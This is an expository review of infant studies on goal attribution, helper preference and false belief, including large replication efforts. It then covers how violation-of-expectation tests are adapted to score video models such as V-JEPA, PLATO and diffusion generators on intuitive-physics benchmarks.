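If infants recognise goals, they might also notice when one agent helps or obstructs another. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet that tried to climb a steep hill and failed. On some trials a Helper pushed it up the hill, and on others a Hinderer pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either one, and they chose the Helper more often. The experimenters took this to mean that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

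Other researchers thought the infants just liked whichever character they had seen when the climber bounced. In reply, Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue and found that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But other teams had trouble replicating the preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

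ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers who run the same study in many laboratories, then studied the question in its fourth project. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. They could include 567 of these infants, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and about 49 per cent of those chose the Helper. They conclude that infants’ preference for the Helper in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier studies estimated, is absent, or develops later.

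The preference could still appear in other experiments. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that 11-month-olds looked more at helpers in a story about a ball. It suggests that this story may produce a larger effect than the hill does, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. The large null result also provides little evidence about goal attribution, because an infant may understand that the climber wants to reach the top without preferring the character that helped it to the one that pushed it down.

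### False beliefs

In the classic test of whether children understand beliefs, psychologists tell children a story in which one character hides a toy and leaves, and a second character then moves it. They ask the children where the first character will look for the toy. Typically, 4-year-olds name the old location, while most 3-year-olds name the place where the toy really is. Many psychologists concluded that children start to understand false beliefs at around 4. Others suspected that younger children understood them but failed the test because of its language and other demands.

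Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, removed the language. An actor hid a toy watermelon slice in a green box, with a yellow box beside it, and on two further trials she reached into the green box again. Then one of four things happened:

- **True belief, green:** the actor watched the yellow box move towards the green one and back. The toy stayed in the green box.
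- **True belief, yellow:** she watched the toy move to the yellow box.
- **False belief, green:** the toy moved to the yellow box while she could not see it.
- **False belief, yellow:** she watched the toy move to the yellow box, but it went back to the green box after she had closed the opening through which she was watching.

Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected to find the toy. The last condition is the most informative. The actor believed the toy was in the yellow box, but it was in the green box, where she had always reached before. Neither the toy's location nor her earlier reaches would therefore lead infants to expect her to reach into the yellow box.

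The statistical evidence was strong (F(1,24) = 16.69, p < 0.0004 for the two false-belief conditions together), but the groups were small. Onishi and Baillargeon tested 56 infants, and each saw only one ending, so there were seven infants for each combination of condition and ending. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that infants have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule correctly predicts where the actor will search in every condition. Onishi and Baillargeon think this explanation is less likely, partly because in other experiments infants predicted where an actor would search when she had to infer the toy's location from clues.

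The next influential study, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), measured where 20 children aged 25 months looked before an agent acted. Most looked first at the place where an agent with a false belief should reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that researchers in two laboratories, including some of the original researchers, repeated the experiment as closely as they could and did not get the same result. A report in Zimmer (2025), *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a review of 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind, in which failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

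Psychologists who had found the effect, including Baillargeon, worked together with others who had failed to find it in the second ManyBabies project. Because even the simplest versions of the looking task had proved unreliable, they decided to test first whether it could detect a more basic distinction, between an agent who knows something and one who doesn't, rather than repeat the 2005 experiment. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, from 47 laboratories.

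Participants watched an animated character, the chaser, pursue another through a forked tunnel. A box stood at each exit, and the fleeing character hid in one of them. While the chaser was out of sight in the tunnel, the researchers measured which exit participants looked at. On the test trial, the fleeing character hid in one box and then switched to the other. The chaser either saw the switch or was away when it happened. Someone who keeps track of what the chaser knows should look mainly at the exit by the occupied box if the chaser saw the switch, and less so if it was away.

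Adults did this. Toddlers looked more at the exit by the occupied box whether or not the chaser knew where to go, and Zimmer reports that this preference was stronger when the chaser was ignorant. A tendency to look at the fleeing character's real location would explain the preference, but not why it was weaker when the chaser knew where to go. The conditions also differed in timing, because the chaser was away for longer when it was ignorant, and nobody has yet explained the pattern.

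However, some evidence from a different task suggests that infants take others' beliefs into account. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes an experiment, run over video calls, in which infants watched rabbits each open one of two boxes. One box held a toy that another character wanted. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, infants looked more at the rabbit that opened the box containing it. When the rabbits falsely believed that the toy was still in its original box, infants looked more at the rabbit that opened the original box. The preferences were small (58 and 57 per cent of looking), but their direction depended on what the rabbits believed.

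### Which findings stand firmer?

The looking-time evidence on goals is firmer than the evidence on helpers or beliefs. Many laboratories have found Woodward's effect, and infants respond the same way when an agent points at, looks at or approaches one of two objects instead of grasping it. Studies with several designs have also found that infants expect agents to act efficiently. In *Better Together* (2024), for example, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when an agent took the harder of two ways to the same outcome, and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. The evidence that infants use an agent's effort to infer how much it values a goal is weaker, because it comes from 80 infants tested by a single team, although the team preregistered the third experiment.

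This comparison is not quite fair, because the findings on goals have not been tested as rigorously. None of the first five ManyBabies projects repeated the toy-swap or barrier experiment. The null results also do not prove that infants lack the abilities tested. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) note that it is hard to tell whether the result on helpers reflects the infants, the choice of task or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. Larger samples cannot settle that, but the null results they produced make it hard to rely on the original experiments, which tested far fewer infants with similar tasks.

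Even for goals, the evidence is less consistent when researchers measure what children predict instead of how they react. In one study, 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy that a hand had grasped before, even though the toy had changed places. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) point out that other studies found such predictions only at later ages. According to *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints* (2021), only adults adjusted their anticipatory looks to obstacles and other limits on what an agent could do. Yet infants of 9 and 12 months appear to take such limits into account, at least roughly, in the barrier experiment.

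The ManyBabies toddlers looked ahead to the correct exit while learning the chase game. In the first pilot study, 68 per cent of their first looks were to that exit. But it was also the exit nearest the hidden character, so a toddler who was only watching for the character to come out would have scored just as well.

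## How is an infant experiment turned into a test of a model?

A video model has no looking time, so researchers need another measure of how unexpected an event is. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) requires only that a system give each video one plausibility score. The system passes if it scores possible videos higher than closely matched impossible ones. The test doesn't depend on how a system produces its scores, so very different systems can take it.

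### Four ways to read a model

When a model predicts missing or future parts of a video, researchers can treat a large prediction error as surprise. This method suits latent video predictors such as V-JEPA, masked pixel predictors such as VideoMAE, and older networks that predict the next few frames. It is hard to apply to generators that start from text alone because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to show such a model the first half of a video and compare its prediction with the second half.

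For diffusion models, researchers can instead compare likelihoods, using the model's error in removing the same noise from each finished video.

Researchers can also have a model generate a video and then judge what happens in it. This works even for commercial models whose internals are secret, but it requires a way to judge the video. Some benchmarks use vision-language models as judges, but Yuan and colleagues object that a video's general look and the wording of the question can sway these models. Other benchmarks compare the generated video with a recording of the real event. Generation is closer to the search task for 2-year-olds than to a looking-time experiment, because the model has to produce an outcome instead of reacting to one.

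Finally, researchers can ask a question or train a probe. Questions suit vision-language models. In *GRASP*, Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) show a model one video and ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ball's path is plausible. Garrido and colleagues show two videos and ask which one breaks the laws of physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and they counted this as an error. A model may also answer wrongly because it never made out the ball, so Jassim and colleagues first test whether it can name shapes, colours and directions of movement.

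Researchers can use probes on any network whose internal activity they can read, but a probe can learn to pass the test from the test's own examples. *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs et al., 2022) introduced InfLevel, a benchmark whose rules forbid all training on its videos. The Allen Institute for AI explains on the benchmark's page that even a linear probe could make feature matching look like physical understanding. A probe trained on labelled examples might learn that "toy at the start, no toy at the end" means "impossible", even if the network itself had no such expectation.

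### The surprise score

To score V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues slide a short window along the video. The model receives the first few frames in the window and predicts the learned summary of the rest. The surprise at time t is the distance between that prediction and the summary that the encoder produces once it has the real frames:

S_t = ‖P(E(past frames)) − Ē(future frames)‖₁

On IntPhys, Riochet and colleagues' benchmark, the window covers 16 frames, or about two seconds, and moves forward two frames at a time. The calculation for a pixel predictor is the same, except that it uses pixels instead of the summary.

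This gives a series of errors, which researchers then reduce to one surprise score per video, usually the mean or the maximum. The pair score is the difference between the two videos:

pair score = surprise(impossible) − surprise(possible)

A positive pair score counts as correct, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it is positive.

The choice between mean and maximum can decide the result. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen on an empty floor and should come out at the fourth of six moments. The errors in this table are invented:

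| Video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball comes out (possible) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Ball never comes out (impossible) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Busy street (possible) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

When the ball comes out, the error jumps briefly because the exact moment is hard to predict. When the ball doesn't come out, the error is a little lower than that peak but lasts as long as the ball is missing. The mean error gives a pair score of about +0.8, which correctly marks the second video as impossible, while the maximum error gives −1 and marks the wrong one.

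The mean does worse when the videos show different scenes. A video of a busy street is hard to predict throughout, so its mean is higher than that of the vanishing-ball video, even though nothing impossible happens in the street. The maximum correctly identifies the vanishing-ball video as the impossible one.

Garrido and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. On IntPhys's object-permanence videos, their largest V-JEPA model misjudged 0.3 per cent of pairs with the mean and 4.4 per cent with the maximum. When they compared a randomly chosen possible video with a randomly chosen impossible one, the possible video had the higher surprise score 38 per cent of the time with the mean and 19 per cent with the maximum.

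Neither method takes into account where in the picture the error arises. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches of each video in which a violation becomes visible and recalculated the pair scores from those patches alone. For a small V-JEPA model early in its training on video from children's head cameras, the two calculations gave different results for 28.7 per cent of pairs. In some of these pairs, the whole-video score was right only because of errors elsewhere in the scene.

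### How the benchmarks match their videos

IntPhys builds its videos in sets of four. In the simplest object-permanence test, a scene begins with one object or two, a screen rises and hides them completely, and the scene ends with one object or two. Combining the beginnings and endings gives two possible videos (1→1 and 2→2) and two impossible ones (1→2 and 2→1). Riochet and colleagues made both kinds from the same frames, pixel for pixel.

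Call the beginnings a₁ and a₂ and the endings b₁ and b₂. Suppose a model ignores the order of events and simply has an error f for each frame, which might be larger when more objects are in view. Its total error on the possible videos a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ is

f(a₁) + f(b₁) + f(a₂) + f(b₂)

The total for the impossible videos, a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, contains the same four terms. Riochet and colleagues compare totals within each set, so this model cannot pass. It might pass if the frames differed even slightly, for instance because the simulator drew a shadow differently in the impossible videos.

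This cancellation works when a video's score is the sum or mean of its frame errors, but not when it is the maximum. If the error is 1 for frames with one object and 2 for frames with two, the maxima are 1 and 2 for the possible videos and 2 and 2 for the impossible ones. A model would pass merely because its error is higher with two objects. Riochet and colleagues scored videos by their worst frame, but their networks stayed near chance when the violation was hidden, so this flaw doesn't seem to have raised their scores.

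Matched frames also don't prevent a model from detecting a sudden jump between consecutive frames, so IntPhys separates violations in plain view from those behind a screen. Riochet and colleagues trained a network to predict simplified images that marked only background, screens and objects, after predicting raw pixels had not produced convincing motion. On object permanence, the network got 7 per cent of sets wrong when the violation was visible and 52 per cent, about the same as guessing, when it was hidden.

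The benchmark tests three principles: objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. For each, it varies the number of objects, how they move and whether a screen hides the violation. In some impossible videos an object vanishes and later returns, so comparing the first and last frames doesn't reveal the violation.

GRASP covers more principles, but its plausible and implausible videos are less closely matched. Jassim and colleagues adapted 16 tests from infant research, covering eight concepts including gravity, support, inertia and collisions. For each test, they made 128 plausible and 128 implausible simulated videos with random colours, textures and camera angles. Their participants judged 80 per cent of the videos correctly on average, while the vision-language models they tested scored at or below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But they designed GRASP for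 questions about single videos. When Garrido and colleagues used it to compare pairs of videos, they found that even untrained networks could score well on some tests by picking up irrelevant differences between the two videos.

InfLevel tests continuity, solidity and gravity with simulated videos and real footage from an infant laboratory. An experimenter might lower a cover over a toy, slide the cover aside and lift it to reveal nothing. Two real videos can't match pixel for pixel, but according to Garrido and colleagues, the laboratory pairs differ visibly only in lighting. In the solidity and gravity tests, whether an object should fall through a cup depends on whether the cup has a bottom, which the model can learn only from an earlier clip. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time, which is too short to carry that information into the test. Weihs et al. ran 60 experiments on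 visual systems of the time and found that they performed at or near chance on all three principles.

Most models scored at chance on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a successor to *IntPhys* with more realistic and complex scenes, while people were nearly perfect.

### ADEPT and PLATO

In two early adaptations of the infant experiments, researchers built part of the knowledge being tested into the model. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presented ADEPT, which represents every scene as a set of separate objects and contains a ready-made physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game. ADEPT learned only to find the objects in each frame and estimate their size, position and speed. It treats everything except screens as an ellipsoid, so it can handle unfamiliar objects but cannot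 detect many changes of shape.

While a ball is behind a screen, ADEPT keeps many estimates of its position and speed. The physics engine moves each estimate forward, and those that fit the next frame gain weight. Under ordinary physics, a ball has almost no probability of vanishing, so if one did, all the estimates could fail to match the frame at once. Smith and colleagues therefore added a small chance at every moment that an object appears, disappears or changes speed for no reason. They calculate surprise from probability, as in the barrier example. If ADEPT gave an empty floor a probability of one in a thousand, seeing it would score about 6.9 nats.

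Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios from infant research, including the rotating screen, using objects that did not appear in its training videos. ADEPT distinguished violations from controls better than chance in all eight, about as accurately as human adults. None of the comparison models, which did not represent objects explicitly, beat chance in all eight. This supports the idea that tracking objects is enough to pass such tests, but it cannot show that a network would learn from video to track objects or learn how they move.

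PLATO, DeepMind's 2022 system, relied more on learning. Its developers gave it an outline of each object in every frame and told it which outlines belonged to the same object over time. From 300,000 short simulated videos, it learned to summarise each object as 16 numbers and predict how those numbers would change. The developers tested it on a new dataset, Physical Concepts, which covers five principles: persistence, continuity, solidity, unchanging features and the direction a ball bounces. Like IntPhys, the dataset builds impossible videos from the frames of possible ones. It also joins the frames so that every neighbouring pair could occur in a possible video, which removes the sudden jumps.

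PLATO's accuracy ranged from 66 per cent for unchanging features to 89 per cent for continuity. A version with a single summary for the whole scene stayed near 50 per cent on three of the five principles, even though it had about four million more parameters. On bounces it came close to PLATO, with 69 per cent against 73. When PLATO was given the object outlines but its predictor was untrained, it showed no surprise effect. Training on about 28 hours of video was enough to produce one.

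These results suggested that a network needed a built-in way to represent separate objects. V-JEPA has none, which is why its high scores on IntPhys attracted attention.

### Where the comparison with infants breaks down

Models do not go through habituation. Most are tested with fixed weights, so nothing carries over from one trial to the next. This removes fatigue and order effects, but it also means the experimenter can't control what is familiar to the model. For a model trained on millions of internet videos, familiarity depends on what those videos contained.

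Infants also see only a few test events before they lose interest, whereas IntPhys has 3,600 test videos for each principle. With so many trials, a very small but consistent difference can produce a high score, so pair accuracy is a poor guide to the size of an effect. On 60 object-permanence pairs, Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA's mean surprise was 0.0078 higher for the impossible videos, on a base of about 0.56. This 1.4 per cent difference was highly significant. In the pooled infant studies, infants looked about 25 per cent longer at the unexpected event. Prediction errors and looking times are different quantities, so this comparison doesn't show that infants are more surprised.

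Researchers can also score a model in many ways after the fact, because they choose the frame rate, the length of the window and how many past frames the model receives. Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths and, on GRASP and InfLevel, reported the best one for each principle. They argue that this shows what a model is capable of, and found that a fixed context of two frames lowered V-JEPA's score only slightly. But picking the best of several results raises even a random score. If a model guessed independently on 60 pairs in each of five settings, its best score would average between 57 and 58 per cent, rather than 50. Results from real settings are correlated, so the gain is usually smaller.

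The two videos in a pair may contain different amounts of motion even when their frames are matched, and an empty floor is easier to predict than a moving ball. Xu and Cai show an IntPhys pair in which three of four V-JEPA models had higher error on the possible video at the point where the violation occurs in the impossible one. They suspect that extra motion in the possible video caused this but have not tested it.

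Riochet and colleagues recruited adults online, not infants, and those adults did poorly on some videos. When an object's path broke behind a screen, their error rate was 47 per cent, close to guessing, so a model that matches people on these videos has not necessarily understood them.

### Why researchers compare with untrained networks

Because of these problems, a model that has learned no physics will not always score 50 per cent. Garrido and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on 20 untrained networks with V-JEPA's design and random weights. Their errors still depend on what is in the video. If the impossible videos in a benchmark contain more motion, for example, an untrained network may have larger errors on them and so score above 50 per cent. The untrained networks serve as a control, like the infants who saw the box beside the rotating screen.

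On IntPhys, whose videos have matched pixels, the untrained networks averaged 51 to 52 per cent. On GRASP's support tests they averaged 58 per cent, and their scores varied so widely that 69 per cent was only one standard deviation above the mean. A trained model's score of 65 per cent on those tests would therefore have been very little evidence of learning.

The comparison with untrained networks also exposed a problem when Garrido and colleagues tried to repair InfLevel. They relabelled the gravity and solidity videos as if every cup had a bottom, so that models no longer needed the earlier clip. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks. The gravity videos now labelled impossible were harder to predict, because the object fell through the cup and bounced on the table, while in the possible ones nothing more happened after the drop.

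However, an untrained network can reveal only the biases that affect its errors. Training might teach a network that edges usually move smoothly, which could let it detect some violations without representing objects. Although beating the untrained networks shows that training made the difference, the comparison doesn't show what the network learned.

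## Are video models surprised by impossible events?

The strongest evidence that video models are surprised by impossible events comes from V-JEPA, the latent video predictor. Garrido and colleagues tested it on three of the benchmarks. Their main model had learned from about two million internet videos, but it had never seen a benchmark video or been trained to tell possible events from impossible ones. It got 98 per cent of the pairs right on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel.

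The other models, VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly higher than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 is a scaled-up version of VideoMAE, which predicts masked pixels. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro are vision-language models, which had to pick the video that broke the laws of physics. Qwen2-VL performed close to chance and often gave each video a probability of about one half.

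### Which violations does V-JEPA detect?

To compare physical principles, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA and tested them against the untrained networks. These are the average pair accuracies, in per cent, for the principles on which training made a statistically reliable difference:

| Benchmark | Principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
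| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Garrido and colleagues found no reliable gain for V-JEPA on solidity, collisions or constant colour in GRASP, or on solidity and gravity in InfLevel. V-JEPA fails on InfLevel because it can't remember the earlier clip that shows whether a cup has a bottom. That doesn't explain the GRASP failures, but Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA processes too few frames per second to follow a collision, and that objects seldom interact in its training videos. V-JEPA's error tends to rise when a single object vanishes, jumps or hovers, but not reliably when one object passes through another.

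The GRASP and InfLevel figures are also best cases, because Garrido and colleagues picked the best context length for each principle. They did the same for the other models, so that choice does not explain V-JEPA's lead.

The IntPhys result held up under large changes to the training. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85 per cent. Most ways of hiding parts of the training videos also gave scores over 85 per cent, and even hiding patches at random lowered the score by only about five points. A model trained on just 128 hours of instructional videos stayed above 70 per cent on every principle, though it saw each hour roughly 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video in total. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

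### A harder version of the same test

V-JEPA made fewer errors than people on IntPhys. On the private test videos, it misjudged about 0.1 per cent of continuity pairs, while the adults in Riochet and colleagues' study misjudged 30 per cent. *IntPhys 2* partly attributes people's errors to the artificial walls that hid the objects.

The new benchmark has 1,416 videos, made in a video game engine with realistic light and shadow. Objects are now hidden by, for example, a rising cloth, a rotating cup, or a barrier that the camera moves behind before coming back. The videos test object permanence, constant features, continuity and solidity, and they come in sets of four, as in the original benchmark. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick lies in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and rolling straight on is impossible. Without the brick, the reverse is true. A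 model that always has a higher error when the ball changes course will therefore get only one of the two pairs right.

Most models did little better than that. The scores are in per cent, and the last column covers 344 videos whose answers Meta, the benchmark's developer, keeps secret:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, secret answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
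| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The scores understate the gap between people and the video predictors. People judged each video on its own, whereas the predictors only had to rank the two videos in a pair. Each model's main-set score is also its best from several runs, often about a dozen. On the videos with secret answers, where each model had a single run, V-JEPA 2 ranked 97 of 172 pairs correctly. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. Meta, which developed both V-JEPA 2 and the benchmark, acknowledged in *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) that "current video models are at or close to chance".

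The Cosmos row also casts doubt on Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that predicting in a learned, abstract space was the key to V-JEPA's success. They drew that conclusion because VideoMAEv2, the pixel predictor they tried, had failed. Cosmos predicts future frames in a compressed form designed for generating video, so the IntPhys 2 paper classes it with the pixel predictors. Yet it scored 85 per cent on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2. VideoMAEv2 may have failed for a reason other than predicting pixels. For instance, unlike Cosmos, it never trained on predicting the future.

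*IntPhys 2* gives limited memory as the most likely reason that models which do so well on the first benchmark fail on the second. Objects stay hidden for longer in the second, and the predictors process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, so when an object should reappear, the model may no longer have a frame that shows it. Complicated scenery can't be the main cause, because V-JEPA 2 scored only 54 per cent on the easy videos of brightly coloured shapes on a tiled floor. Camera movement can't be the main cause either, because both V-JEPA models did slightly worse when the camera stood still.

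Small rendering differences might also contribute to the poor scores on IntPhys 2, where the clouds can differ slightly even when the same scene is rendered twice. On IntPhys, which has no such differences, V-JEPA's error was only 1.4 per cent higher on videos that violated object permanence than on possible ones, so even small rendering differences might cancel out a gap of that size. If so, the poor scores would partly reflect a measure that is easily disturbed, and not only missing knowledge.

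One way to check is to train a probe on labelled examples instead of using the surprise score. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, did this with a larger V-JEPA 2. On scenes it had not seen in training, the probe correctly distinguished possible videos from impossible ones 58 per cent of the time. A probe on VideoMAEv2 was correct 49 per cent of the time. So V-JEPA 2 contains some relevant information, but a simple probe can't extract much of it. The scores above for vision-language models date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models that companies have released since.

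### What raises the prediction error?

An object that teleports breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves in a way that rarely occurs in natural video, so either could explain a model's surprise. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate these explanations by mirroring some benchmark videos from left to right, turning others upside down and playing others backwards. They say that all three changes preserve the motion statistics. Mirrored videos remain physically possible, but the other two changes can produce impossible events, such as a ball falling upwards or speeding up along level ground without a push.

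On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise increased for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones, as expected if it tracked physics. On IntPhys, the opposite happened, and surprise increased only for mirrored videos.

Both results are hard to interpret. V-JEPA's training program mirrored clips at random, but its published settings list no upside-down or reversed clips. The model might therefore have a higher error on an upside-down GRASP video because the whole scene looks unfamiliar, even if it has learned nothing about gravity. The random mirroring also makes the IntPhys result stranger, since training should have made mirrored videos familiar. A ball rolling at a steady speed is just as physically plausible in reverse, so a model that understood physics would have no reason to react to some of the reversed videos. Hu and colleagues presented this work as a conference poster, and their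 abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

Unusual motion also can't easily explain V-JEPA's best results, because nothing visibly jumps when a violation happens behind a screen. On the private IntPhys test, V-JEPA misjudged only 0.6 per cent of the pairs with hidden violations of object permanence, and none of the pairs with hidden changes of shape. It must therefore keep some information about the object while the object is out of sight. A trace of the object's colour and shape from the earlier frames might be enough, without any belief that the object is still there.

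Hristov and colleagues ran a more telling test of a related skill. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at the height of the platform or keep falling:

| | Platform below | Opening below |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | possible | impossible |
| Ball keeps falling | impossible | possible |

V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest. Across 256 versions of the scene, its average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether there was a platform or an opening beneath it. The higher error is correct only for the opening. A test that used only the opening would therefore suggest that V-JEPA 2 expects unsupported objects to fall, even though its error depends on the ball's path and not on what lies beneath it. The original V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on GRASP's support tests may have a similar cause, but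 nobody has run this experiment on that model.

Hristov and colleagues also tried using the error to detect impossible videos. They chose a threshold on separate scenes and labelled any video above it as impossible. This wrongly labelled about 69 per cent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. In another experiment, on videos of interacting objects, a smaller V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the researchers replaced a clip with a single repeated frame, and a lower error when they shifted the colours of the whole clip. The error evidently responds to many things besides physics, so it is informative only when a test controls for them.

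If a high score did reflect the violation, the extra error should appear where the violation is visible. Xu and Cai checked this by comparing their marked-patch scores with whole-picture scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, PLATO's test dataset. For their small V-JEPA, early in its training, the two scores compared as follows:

| | Right in the marked patches | Wrong in the marked patches |
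|---|---|---|
| **Right over the whole picture** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole picture** | 24 | 60 |

The model was therefore right on 66 pairs (44 per cent) over the whole picture and on 71 (47 per cent) in the marked patches, both below chance. At this stage the network had learned nothing that either measure could detect, so the disagreement between them reveals little about models that pass the test. The measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs both before training and at the end of it, when accuracy was still near 50 per cent.

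On continuity, the large original V-JEPA rose from about 68 per cent when error was measured over the whole picture to 73 per cent when it was measured only in the marked patches, as expected if its error came from the violation. Another small model, trained on a different set of head-camera videos, fell from about 80 to 54 per cent, so most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the picture. None of the four models Xu and Cai tested reached 50 per cent by either measure when the violation was a ball bouncing in the wrong direction.

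### Do diffusion models rank possible events higher?

Most video generators are diffusion models. For these, Yuan and colleagues use LikePhys, which treats the clip with the lower denoising error as more likely. The error, or loss, for a clip x is the squared difference between the added noise ε and the model's estimate ε̂, averaged over different noise samples and noise levels t:

L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²

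Apart from how it weights the noise levels, this is an upper limit on how improbable the clip is for the model:

−log p(x) ≤ L(x) + C

C is the same for every clip. Let δ(x) be the gap between the two sides. For a valid clip x⁺ and an invalid one x⁻, it follows that

log p(x⁺) − log p(x⁻) = [L(x⁻) − L(x⁺)] + [δ(x⁺) − δ(x⁻)]

In LikePhys, Yuan and colleagues compare the denoising losses of two clips, averaging each loss over ten evenly spaced noise levels. They can't measure the gap between each clip's loss and its negative log-likelihood, but if the gaps are about equal, the clip with the lower loss is also more probable under the model.

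They simulated 12 scenarios, such as a swinging pendulum, a waving cloth and water running from a tap, in ten variations each. Variation r has M_r valid clips and N_r invalid ones, and LikePhys compares every valid clip with every invalid one. The plausibility preference error is the share of comparisons that the model gets wrong:

PPE = (1/R) Σ_r (1/(M_r·N_r)) Σ_j Σ_k 1[L(x⁺_{r,j}) ≥ L(x⁻_{r,k})]

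R is the number of variations, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a variation has two valid clips with losses of 0.20 and 0.24, and three invalid ones with losses of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.26. The first valid clip has a higher loss than one of the invalid clips, and the second has a higher loss than two of them, so the error is 3/6, or 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

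Across 12 generators, the average error ranged from 60.8 per cent for AnimateDiff, an early model, to 43.6 per cent for Hunyuan. Seven models beat chance on average, none by more than seven percentage points. This is a weak result because some of the violations are crude. For example, every scenario includes clips with their frames out of order, which a model could reject just because the motion is jerky.

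Some of the errors are too consistent to be due to chance. On the waving cloth, eight of the 12 models had a lower loss on the impossible clip in more than 75 per cent of comparisons. Yuan and colleagues suspect that impossible events are sometimes visually simpler. In one of the invalid clips, part of the cloth suddenly freezes, and a motionless cloth is presumably easier to denoise than a fluttering one. If so, the loss partly measures how complicated a clip is, and a high error rate doesn't show that a model has learned false physics.

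Yuan and colleagues report that models do worst on fluids and best on shadows. Averaged over the 12 models, the error is lowest for shadows, at about 42 per cent, but it is higher for cloth (56 per cent) and rigid objects (52 per cent) than for fluids (48 per cent). Fluids are still a problem for the best models, though. The top three all preferred the impossible river in about two thirds of comparisons.

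Larger models generally did better. Wan's error fell from 48.0 per cent with 1.3 billion parameters to 43.8 per cent with 14 billion, but CogVideoX's rose slightly, from 48.2 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 49.8 per cent with 5 billion. The largest models are also mostly newer and use a different architecture, so comparisons between model families can't isolate the effect of size. Models trained on more data also tended to have lower error, though this trend was less clear. Most models improved when they processed more frames at once.

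The LikePhys ranking partly agrees with how people rank the models when they rate the physics of generated videos. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. This means that in about 72 per cent of pairs of models, the model with the lower error also got higher ratings from people.

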